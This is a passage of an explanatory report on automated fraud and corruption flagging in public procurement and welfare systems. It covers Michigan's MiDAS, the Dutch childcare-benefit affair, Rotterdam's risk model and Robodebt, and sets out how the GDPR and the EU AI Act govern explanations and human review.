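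| Narrow specification | Only one manufacturer's probes are light enough | Heavy probes hurt the operators' wrists | The opinion of operators at another hospital |
| Few bidders | Two firms bid, compared with seven last time | The others had no stock | Telephone calls to the other five |
| Linked bidders | Both firms give the same telephone number | They share a reception desk | The company register and the lease |

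Each flag comes with its reason, so the auditor can check it. If the repair records show that all six scanners failed in the same week, the deadline is no longer suspicious. The auditor can also ask the hospital a precise question without accusing anyone of bribery.

The most common indicator, a single bidder, did not appear because there were two bids. A corrupt buyer can easily avoid that flag by having the favoured firm ask a friend to submit a higher offer. Resimić warns that bidders who learn which indicators count as high-risk can adjust their behaviour to avoid them. Indicators that everybody can understand carry this risk. In the example, the second bid created a new trace, the telephone number the two firms shared, but more careful firms would have used different numbers.

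Corruption flags often share a cause, so they can't simply be added up. Suppose that 5% of tenders are rigged, and that short deadlines are four times as common among rigged tenders as among honest ones. A short deadline then raises the chance of rigging from 5% to about 17%. If having few bidders is also four times as common among rigged tenders, and the two signs are independent, both together raise the chance to about 46%. But short deadlines also deter bidders. If a short deadline always leads to few bidders, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 17%. A combined score that ignores this overlap will overstate the risk, and an auditor who sees only the score can't correct it.

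More indicators also produce more false positives. Guangzhou's trading platform uses over 80 indicators and has applied them to more than 138,000 projects, according to Chen Zeyun (陈泽云, 2026) in *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”*. If each of 80 indicators wrongly flagged 1% of honest tenders, independently of the others, about 55% of honest tenders would get at least one flag.

Some patterns only appear across several tenders. Wang describes five or six firms that often bid together, with the same one always winning. If six equally good firms bid against each other ten times, the chance of one firm winning every time would be about one in ten million. But real firms aren't equally good. A firm that owns the only nearby quarry might have an 80% chance of winning each road contract, and it would win ten in a row about 11% of the time. The auditor therefore has to check for this kind of advantage before accusing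 anyone of running a cartel.

Phoenix reports a simpler pattern from the city of Wugang in Hunan. A state company had divided work on the two side lanes of a main road into one contract of about 3.25 million yuan and another of about 2.77 million. Construction contracts of more than 4 million yuan must go to open tender. A program that looks for split projects flagged the pair, and officials found that the buyer, location, type of work and source of money were the same. The discipline commission opened an investigation into three people, including the company's chairman and general manager. Each contract looked lawful by itself, but anyone can add the two amounts and see that the total is over the threshold. The flag doesn't show whether somebody split the work for a bribe or just to avoid months of paperwork.

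The Ecuadorian paper describes a method that searches public comments on tenders for accusatory language. If a losing bidder writes that only one brand of pump can meet the specification, the auditor has an allegation to test, although losing bidders also have reasons to complain about fair tenders.

### What reviewers did with the alerts

The city of Hefei's trading centre built its bidding software, a language model, with the company iFLYTEK. According to city figures reported by Xinhua, human experts later reviewed 657 of the projects the software had monitored and unanimously adopted its findings in 599 of them (91.17%). The report doesn't describe the other 58.

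The adoption rate is weak evidence that the findings were right. In one tender for lifts, five experts approved everything in a report that the system had produced in 15 minutes. The evaluation would normally have taken them three and a half hours. They may have approved the report because it was correct, or because they were too tired to check it carefully. Hefei could test this by putting a few deliberate errors into the reports and counting how many the experts find.

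Hefei's collusion alerts are easier to judge because they include the evidence. In a sewer project, the system found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors in two supposedly independent bids. A reviewer can check these matches by comparing the two documents. Some may be innocent, for example if both firms copied a badly typed paragraph from the buyer's tender notice, so the software should first exclude anything that also appears in the notice. Officials say such alerts have helped to solve 324 collusion cases, but they don't say how many alerts uncovered no collusion.

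Zhejiang's water authority uses software to influence experts before they mark bids. Ji (吉, 2026), in *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界*, explains that the system picks out the relevant parts of each technical plan and offers reference points, but leaves the marks to the experts. It warns them if they deviate too far from its own assessment. In a pilot, the average deviation was 5.1%, at least 75% less than before.

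The authority presents this as a more uniform standard, but experts would also move closer to the software if they simply deferred to it. The authority gives them a reason to defer, since it reviews large deviations afterwards and considers them when supervising and rating the experts. Such a review might well have exposed the marks in Jiangshan, but it could equally penalise an expert who recognises an unusual design as a good one. An engineer quoted in the article warns that the software may underrate innovative plans that go beyond its historical data.

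A draft revision of China's bidding law would require buyers to publish the main reasons for choosing a winner. Xinhua's *China mulls law revision to improve bidding oversight, curb corruption* (2026) reports that the national legislature received the draft for a first reading in June. Under this rule, an expert could depart from the software's assessment as long as the published reasons were sound, and an auditor alerted to high marks could test those reasons.

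Brazil uses alerts early enough to change a tender. Resimić mentions Alice, a bot that the Office of the Comptroller General developed to curb corruption in procurement, and the federal audit court has adopted it too. Alice scans newly published tender notices and messages auditors about those with warning signs. In the hospital example, an auditor who received such a message on the second day could ask for a longer deadline. The other five firms might then bid, and nobody would need to prove that the hospital had meant to keep them out. But Alice's existence doesn't show how often auditors act on its messages.

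In Ukraine, automatic risk indicators are one of several grounds on which the State Audit Service may start monitoring a tender. If it does, the auditors must publish their decision and the ground for it in Prozorro, the public procurement system. A hospital accused of setting an eight-day deadline can reply with its repair records, and journalists and rival bidders can follow the exchange. Publication also makes it harder for a powerful buyer to have the matter dropped. But the duty to publish begins only when an auditor opens a case, so it does not protect against an auditor who sees the alert and decides not to open one.

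## Wrongful accusations and what investigations found

The fullest records of automated flags going wrong come from benefit systems, because people wrongly accused of benefit fraud can appeal, sue or talk to a journalist. When an auditor drops a corruption alert, hardly anyone outside the office knows. Courts, auditors, parliaments and reporters have examined four benefit cases closely: unemployment insurance in Michigan, childcare benefit in the Netherlands, welfare in Rotterdam, and the Australian scheme known as Robodebt. Missing reasons contributed to the harm, but much more in some cases than in others.

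### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced its thirty-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. By August 2015 it had charged more than 40,000 people with fraud.

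In a December 2020 ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS looked for conflicts between employers' records and claimants' own reports. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, then applied "logic trees", short chains of if-then rules that the agency had supplied. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days (14 for those who used paper), the system made a finding of fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had said that any false information was unintentional.

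MiDAS could not distinguish lies from mistakes, although the penalties were only for people who had lied. Kristen Mendyk, one of five people who sued, acknowledged misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. The agency charged her $9,355 for the overpayment and $22,702 in penalties.

MiDAS could also create a false conflict by dividing a quarter's wages evenly among its weeks. The agency decided that another of the five, Khadija Cole, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, or $9,534.85 in total. If someone earned that total in the last six weeks of a quarter, after claiming benefits for seven weeks without work and truthfully reporting no wages for each, the average would make all seven reports look false.

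The agency demanded $4,706 from Cole, plus a penalty of four times that amount. She later signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud and paid about a third of the debt. Her case is good evidence of how the averaging worked, but it doesn't establish that she was innocent.

### How many accusations were wrong

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its accusations were wrong. It comes from a review of 22,427 cases, which did not cover everyone the agency accused. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan repeated the plaintiffs' claim that Michigan's Auditor General carried out this review. A federal appeals court relied on the figure in 2019. But the plaintiffs' lawyer later conceded that the state had never produced such a report and that the number came from news articles. Gilman attributes the review to the agency.

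Robert Charette's 2018 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that the agency eventually concluded that 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. Together these come to about 44,000 wrong findings, which matches the total in a television report that Gilman cites. An error rate of 44% is still a serious problem, but the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of human review, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

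The financial damage is harder to count. Gilman's article gives two different figures for the number of bankruptcies, more than 1,000 and over 11,000. It also describes foreclosures, suicide attempts, and people who struggled to find work because a background check showed a finding of fraud.

### What the notices left out

The questionnaire told claimants that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" had come up. It did not specify what the question was or warn them that the agency would treat a failure to reply as fraud.

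The agency could easily have written a clearer form. Its older questionnaires had included facts about the allegation, and the consultancy CSG had advised it to add a title that mentioned fraud, a statement that the employer had supplied evidence, and the amount at stake. The agency adopted none of these suggestions, and its new form also dropped the facts about the allegation. But CSG also wanted fewer answers that would clear a claimant, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

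After finding fraud, the agency sent the claimant two notices with the same title and form number. One gave the reason for the overpayment, such as that the claimant had left a job voluntarily. The other dealt with fraud and began, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information". It gave no facts to support this, and often the agency had none. In many cases, the agency had treated the claimant's failure to answer its questionnaire as fraud.

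An explanation would have helped many of the people who read their mail. Someone who learned that the agency had averaged their wages could have sent payslips for the weeks in question. But it would not have helped people who didn't know about the accusation or couldn't reach anyone to dispute it. Many claimants never saw the questionnaire, because MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims and posted questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer had any reason to open. According to Gilman, the agency also left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

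### What the courts decided

In March 2021, in a second *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* ruling, district judge David Lawson found that the questionnaire fell far short of the notice the Constitution requires, because claimants could not answer a suspicion they did not know about. He also found the fraud notice inadequate. The overpayment notice gave enough detail, he said, but came too late. He added that the remedy would cost little, since the state only had to add a basic reason to its standard forms.

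Michigan's Auditor General had similarly concluded in an April 2016 report that the agency needed to give claimants the facts and reasoning behind any suspicion that they had given false information.

Lawson did not rule for the plaintiffs, who still had to show how the bad forms had affected them. The evidence on that was unclear. Someone had opened the account of Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, 22 times between the first questionnaire and the finding of fraud a year later. She testified that she might not have read the documents. But Lawson allowed claims against two senior officials over their role in approving the forms.

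The appeals court ended those claims in June 2023. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (published by FindLaw), it held that the two officials had immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such forms were unlawful in the plaintiffs' circumstances. The remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and they had 30 days to object before the finding became final. The agency took money from them only months or years later. The court expressly left open whether the forms had violated the Constitution.

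The litigation produced no final ruling that an unexplained fraud flag is unconstitutional, but it did change the system. In a separate case, Michigan agreed to suspend collections and review its earlier findings, and in 2017 the legislature banned fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies. The state refunded $20.8 million, and a class action against the agency ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement.

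### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

Dutch parents can receive state help with childcare costs. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these reviewers received no information about why an application had scored highly. Like the council reviewer who sees only 0.87, they had a score without an explanation, but here a family's income depended on the result.

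Gilman writes that the parents could not find out why they were accused or which evidence was missing from their applications, but still had to prove their innocence. As many as 30,000 parents faced fraud accusations and repayment demands, often for thousands of euros. The authorities took more than 1,600 children from affected families into care.

In 2020, the Dutch data-protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality, including as an indicator in the risk model, was unlawful and discriminatory. Gilman also cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely to be identified for fraud. This ratio alone doesn't show how much the model contributed, because officials had other ways of choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, notes that it is still unclear how large a role the model played.

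Much of the harm came from what happened after selection. Suppose a parent received €10,000 in benefit for childcare that cost €12,000, and could prove paying only €1,900 of the remaining €2,000. The tax authority read the law strictly and could demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court supported that reading until 2019. A clear explanation might have helped the parent find a missing receipt for €100, but it would not have reduced the debt if there was no receipt.

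A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament, and the government resigned the following month. Gilman quotes a parliamentary investigation that traced officials' mistrust to an "assumption that eighty percent of the recipients were fraudsters". An official who starts from that assumption may see little need to ask why a file was flagged.

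If the reviewers had seen "not a Dutch national" among the reasons for a high score, one of them might have objected years earlier. Showing them the reasons would probably have done more to expose the discrimination than to resolve individual cases.

### Inside Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam's welfare model is the best documented of the four systems because Lighthouse Reports obtained a working copy. After freedom of information requests and months of negotiation, the city handed over the model and its source code. It refused to release the training data but accidentally included real records in the code behind some charts.

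From 2017 to 2021, the model gave about 30,000 people on welfare a score between 0 and 1. It used 315 inputs, including age, gender, spoken Dutch, length of the last relationship, and caseworkers' opinions. The score combined values from 500 decision trees. Each tree assigned a person a value based on up to nine yes-or-no questions, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of those before it. The answer to an early question could determine which questions followed, so being a woman might raise one person's score and lower another's.

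*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports republished by the Pulitzer Center, follows an imaginary 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam through a risk ranking. The reporters changed his details one at a time until he became "Sara", a struggling single mother. Rank 30,000 is the highest risk, and everyone ranked above 27,000 could face an investigation.

| Change | Places moved | New rank |
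|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The last change takes Sara over the flagging threshold, but it isn't the only reason for her flag. The effect of each change depends on the changes made before it, so a different order could give different numbers. None of the changes is evidence of fraud.

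One input to Rotterdam's model recorded a person's language as a number. About half the people in the data had a 0, and the city could not say what 0 meant. The model also recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so "shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes would affect a fraud score.

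To test for unequal treatment, Lighthouse Reports copied the training data and changed one characteristic for everyone. People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when the data listed them as having poor Dutch rather than good Dutch, and 1.25 times as likely when it listed them as women rather than men. The city withheld the results of its investigations, so the reporters couldn't check whether some groups really had broken the rules more often, or how often the model was wrong about each group.

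The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. About 21% of randomly investigated recipients had broken a rule, whether deliberately or by mistake. If the 50% means that the model found violations 1.5 times as often, about 32% of the people it flagged had broken a rule and about two-thirds had not. Age had by far the largest influence on the score, and being young raised it, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

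Investigators received referrals from the top of this ranked list. Some checked bank statements and proof of address. Others visited people's homes, where they reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. Investigators with no specific allegation to test might be expected to search that broadly. But even an accurate list of reasons would not have given them an allegation, because "young, female, two children, poor Dutch" explains a high score but gives an investigator nothing to check.

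Such a list might have led Rotterdam to suspend the model sooner. The city changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. That same year, a city councillor insisted that the model had no bias, which would have been harder to say if every referral had listed gender and language.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation rather than a complicated model. From 2015, it compared the annual incomes in people's tax records with the fortnightly incomes they had declared while on benefits. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned this average every fortnight.

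In a simplified example, a woman earns $1,600 a fortnight from her job for the first half of the year. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | None | $600 |
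| Benefit due under the average | Not applicable | $300 |

Her annual income of $20,800, divided by 26 fortnights, averages $800 a fortnight. At that income she should have received $300 a fortnight instead of $600, so the system calculates a debt of 13 × $300, or $3,900. In fact she declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The average would be right only for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, which is not the case for people who lose their jobs.

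Any official could have explained this calculation in a short letter, but Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters left out important information. Even a complete explanation would not have made the debt lawful, because the law based entitlement on what a person had earned in each fortnight, and an annual average is not evidence of that. The government conceded this in November 2019 in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid. The government later agreed to refund hundreds of millions of dollars to other people.

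The royal commission's 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that the averaging did not fit the law. The officials responsible understood how the averaging worked but went ahead without lawful authority for it.

A clear explanation can still help people fight a wrong decision. The woman in the example would see at once that the $800 figure was wrong for the months when she had no job. But to prove it, she would have to find old payslips, possibly from an employer that had closed. Some people would pay instead, because an official letter with correct arithmetic looks convincing.

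### What an explanation could have changed

These cases failed in three different ways, and better explanation software would address only one of them. In Rotterdam, nobody could give the reasons for a score in a form an investigator could check. In Michigan, the agency knew its rules but left them out of its forms. In Australia, the rule was easy to explain, but the answer was still wrong.

| Failure | Main example | What a good explanation would have changed | What it would have left in place |
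|---|---|---|---|
| The output could not be explained | Rotterdam | Officials might have noticed the role of gender and language | No evidence of fraud to investigate |
| It could have been explained but was not | MiDAS | Claimants who read the forms could have sent the right evidence | Unread questionnaires and the rule that silence meant fraud |
| It could be explained and was wrong | Robodebt | People could have spotted the false assumption | Debts with no legal basis |

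The Dutch affair combined several failures. Reviewers lacked the reasons for a score, the authority did not tell parents which evidence was missing, and the repayment rule was strict, though easy to explain. Michigan's averaging had the same flaw as Robodebt's, so some people's calculations would still have been wrong even if the notices had explained them better.

These failures need different remedies. An office can replace a model like Rotterdam's or stop using it to select people, and it can rewrite a form in an afternoon. For a rule like Robodebt's, it needs a lawyer to check whether the calculation proves what the law requires, and managers who will act on the lawyer's answer.

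### Other causes

Michigan had very few people left to catch mistakes, and those who remained applied the same logic trees as the software. The agency's witness in the court case said a human examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the records listed the software as making the last changes to her files, a few seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. CSG had recommended that an examiner review every proposed finding, although an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval.

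The burden of proof also fell on the accused. Dutch parents had to document their innocence, Australians had to find old payslips, and in Michigan the agency treated silence as guilt. This burden matters more when the agency gives no reasons, since people who don't know the allegation can't tell which documents to keep or send. But it is a separate problem from the missing reasons, because an unexplained flag would do much less harm to innocent people if the agency had to prove its case before taking any money.

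Money was another pressure. According to Gilman, the penalties that Michigan collected rose from $3 million a year to $69 million. Robodebt entered Australia's 2015 federal budget as a way to save money. An agency has little incentive to look for false accusations if it profits from them until someone sues. One Michigan official testified that he had repeatedly recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud, without success. By 2014, Michigan's agency was also losing appeals before administrative judges, one of whom wrote that its evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter".

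### Why failures are a biased sample

Parliaments don't open inquiries into unexplained flags that a benefits office cleared within a day, so inquiries are good at showing how harm happened in the cases they examine, but they can't show how often unexplained flags cause harm. Even if every known scandal involved missing reasons, flags in systems without scandals might lack reasons just as often.

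Michigan cut its staff, removed the facts from its questionnaire and automated its decisions at about the same time. Because these causes coincided, court records cannot show how many false findings would have remained if the agency had changed only the questionnaire. The records also contain claims that one side never had to prove, as the history of the 93% figure illustrates.

Randomly chosen cases, like the ones DWP mixes into its referrals, would allow a better comparison. Rotterdam had some of the data for such a comparison because it kept investigating randomly chosen recipients while it used the model. When the reporters asked whether investigators had found more fraud in some groups than in others, the city declined to say.

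## What European data-protection and AI law requires

In Rotterdam and at the Dutch tax authority, software picked people out and officials then reviewed them. That review makes a large difference in European law because the strictest rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, apply to decisions that software makes alone. The Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also covers software that only helps a person decide, but its main duties for fraud systems don't start until December 2027.

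### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

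A benefits office or tax authority would normally need a law authorising it to make fully automated decisions. Recital 71 of the GDPR, an introductory note that courts use to interpret the regulation, mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as purposes for which a law may allow such decisions. A fully automatic finding of fraud can therefore be lawful in Europe. But in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that the authorising law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. It must also require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination.

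"Automated processing" doesn't have to involve AI. An averaging rule like Robodebt's would count just as much as a neural network.

On a plain reading, Article 22 does not apply once a person reviews the case, because the decision no longer rests solely on software. But under guidelines that European data-protection regulators adopted in 2018, the review counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The arrangement that consultants proposed in Michigan, in which an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, would probably fail that test.

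### A score that counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency about the data behind that information. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

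If the court had accepted that argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision, and the lender that did make the decision generally wouldn't have known how the score was calculated. The court avoided this gap by holding that the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), a law firm's commentary, points out that this extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score.

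Whether a fraud score counts as a decision depends on which outcome is at issue. In the earlier benefits example, if reviewers judge every claim correctly, 14% of flagged claims are refused, far short of "almost all". But every flag leads to a review, and in some offices every flag also stops a payment. There, the score could count as the decision to suspend the payment but not as the decision to refuse the claim.

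As with Hefei's experts, a high rate of agreement between reviewers and the software wouldn't show whether the reviewers draw strongly on the score or the software is accurate. The ruling gives no method for telling these apart, but an office could test its reviewers with some deliberately wrong flags. It could also hide the score from them, as DWP does, which would make it hard for them to draw strongly on it.

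The SCHUFA ruling may not apply to an authority that does its own scoring. The court stressed that the case involved three parties, whereas a tax authority that scores returns for its own inspectors both holds the score and makes the decision. Its lawyers could argue that this avoids the gap in legal protection that concerned the court in SCHUFA. A taxpayer's lawyer could reply that a score has the same effect on the taxpayer whoever calculated it. The taxpayer's argument seems stronger if the inspector sees only a score, such as 0.87, because the inspector then knows no more about the calculation than the lender in SCHUFA did.

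### What an explanation must contain

A person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

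An expert appointed by an Austrian court recommended that CK receive the data behind each factor, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated the same way in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was true.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the agency couldn't refuse on the ground that its calculation was too complicated to explain. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), another law firm's commentary, summarises the ruling as a duty to provide detailed information on the data and formulas. That summary is a poor guide to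 compliance, because a company that sent only its formula would still break the rule.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. If a claimant learned that the system would not have flagged her had her address matched her tax record, she could correct the address. But the ruling doesn't settle which counterfactuals an office has to disclose if there are several.

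The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, so a correct report on the evidence against an invoice would not be enough if the scoring model had flagged the invoice for another reason. The court required an explanation because people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't know what led to it. Judge Lawson made much the same point about Michigan's questionnaire.

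A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance like that. A benefits office therefore can't refuse to explain a decision to a claimant just because a software company owns the model. But it can still make the claimant wait. CK had already won a ruling in Austria in October 2019, more than five years before the CJEU's judgment.

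If a flag falls outside Article 22, the right to an explanation becomes doubtful. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions, so it may cover other cases too, but the court ruled only on automated ones. The person can still ask for a copy of their personal data, and in CK's case the court treated the credit profile itself as available to her. A claimant might therefore learn that her score was 0.87 but have no clear right under the GDPR to find out why.

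### Which fraud systems the AI Act calls high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, many of which it lists by use in Annex III. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Recital 58 refers to systems used to determine whether recipients are legitimately entitled to their benefits, which is very close to the purpose of a fraud check. This makes it harder for an office to argue that its fraud model only selects claims for checking and doesn't evaluate eligibility.

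Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026, and Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a recruitment tool, which can be high-risk even if it only supports a human recruiter. Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that do a preparatory task, but the exemption is never available for profiling, which means evaluating people automatically from their personal data. Scoring claimants for fraud is profiling, so an office can't avoid the duties by calling its flags preparatory. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines will not be binding even in their final form.

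Point 5(b) lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The exception applies only to this credit entry, so a benefits office can't rely on it for its own fraud detection. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Commission's draft requires fraud detection to be the system's main intended purpose, and checks for money laundering don't qualify. A bank therefore couldn't use the exception for a model that mainly sets credit limits and occasionally spots forged payslips. Systems that check for money laundering usually don't need the exception, because they don't assess creditworthiness and so fall outside point 5(b).

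Annex III also lists several uses of AI by law enforcement authorities. Under recital 59, these do not include systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities. They also exclude systems for financial intelligence units, which receive banks' reports of suspicious activity, when the units analyse information as an administrative task.

The recital doesn't exempt these bodies from the other entries in Annex III. If a tax authority also pays childcare benefit, as the Dutch one did, its model for benefit applications could be high-risk while a nearly identical model for income tax returns was not. The 2026 amendments left the substance of Annex III unchanged, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026).

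The Act also applies only to AI. Recital 12 excludes software that merely executes rules written entirely by people. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees would be covered, but Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees probably would not, although they did at least as much damage. In Europe, people harmed by such systems would have to rely on the GDPR and ordinary administrative law.

### What the Act would give reviewers and claimants

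Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow people to oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. This is the only rule discussed here meant to help the reviewer as well as the person flagged.

It does not require a reasoning chain for every flag. A supplier could try to comply by adding a chart of Shapley attributions, although these charts did not improve analysts' decisions in the experiments. Or it could tell reviewers that about 14 in every 100 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent. That would help them interpret a flag correctly, but they still wouldn't know what to look for.

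Article 26 of the AI Act sets duties for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell people when a listed system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is short for fraud work, because a claimant who first hears of an accusation a year after the flag might find that the record of how the system produced the flag no longer exists.

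Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions that a person made with the system's help.

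The right is broader than the GDPR's in that respect, but it may produce a less detailed explanation. Suppose an office writes, "Software selected your claim for review, and a caseworker then found that you had not declared your wages." The office could argue that it has complied because this describes the system's role and the main element of the decision. A claimant's lawyer would answer that the explanation isn't meaningful because it doesn't say why the software selected the claim. The CJEU has yet to decide the point.

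Article 86 also does little for people whom reviewers clear. In the benefits example, 4,950 honest claimants face a review. If the office approves their claims without delay, they have no harmful decision to ask about, and they will not learn why the system flagged them or whether it will do so again.

### When the AI Act's duties start

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the law responsible as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The current dates are:

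| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| High-risk classification, human oversight and deployers' duties for systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems | 2 August 2030 |

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. It postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the amendments don't mention it, so it appears to have kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous online guide, also gives this date.

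But Article 86 applies only to decisions based on a high-risk system, and the rule that makes a system high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. An authority could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk yet, so there is nothing to explain. A claimant could argue that listing a system in Annex III is enough to identify it as high-risk. The authority's argument fits the structure of the Act better, although the claimant's is more consistent with the decision to leave Article 86 unchanged. Until a court settles the matter, anyone who wants an explanation should probably also request it under the GDPR.

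The 2030 deadline could matter more to benefit claimants than the one in 2027. Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start in December 2027 don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A city that first used a fraud model on 1 November 2027 could therefore have 33 months to comply, while one that waited until 3 December would have to comply at once. Fraud models need frequent retraining, and the amending law doesn't specify whether training the same model on newer cases is a significant design change, so an office that wants more time will presumably argue that it isn't.

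### A bank's decision about a customer

From July 2027, the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation will give banks a more specific rule. Article 76 allows them to make automated decisions, including with AI, if the system uses only data from their required customer checks. A person must meaningfully intervene in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

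Suppose a bank closes a café's account and reports the café to the authorities because of an alert about repeated cash deposits. The café can ask why it lost the account, but not about the report. If both decisions rest on the same deposits, fully explaining the closure would practically reveal the report, so the bank will be tempted to answer vaguely. The restriction has a good purpose, since a money launderer who hears about a report can move the money. But an honest café owner can't tell whether a vague answer protects an investigation or hides a mistake, such as treating takings from a festival stall as suspicious.

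The rule does fill one gap. It gives rights to customers, who may be companies, whereas the GDPR protects only individuals.

### A benefit claim paused on a flag

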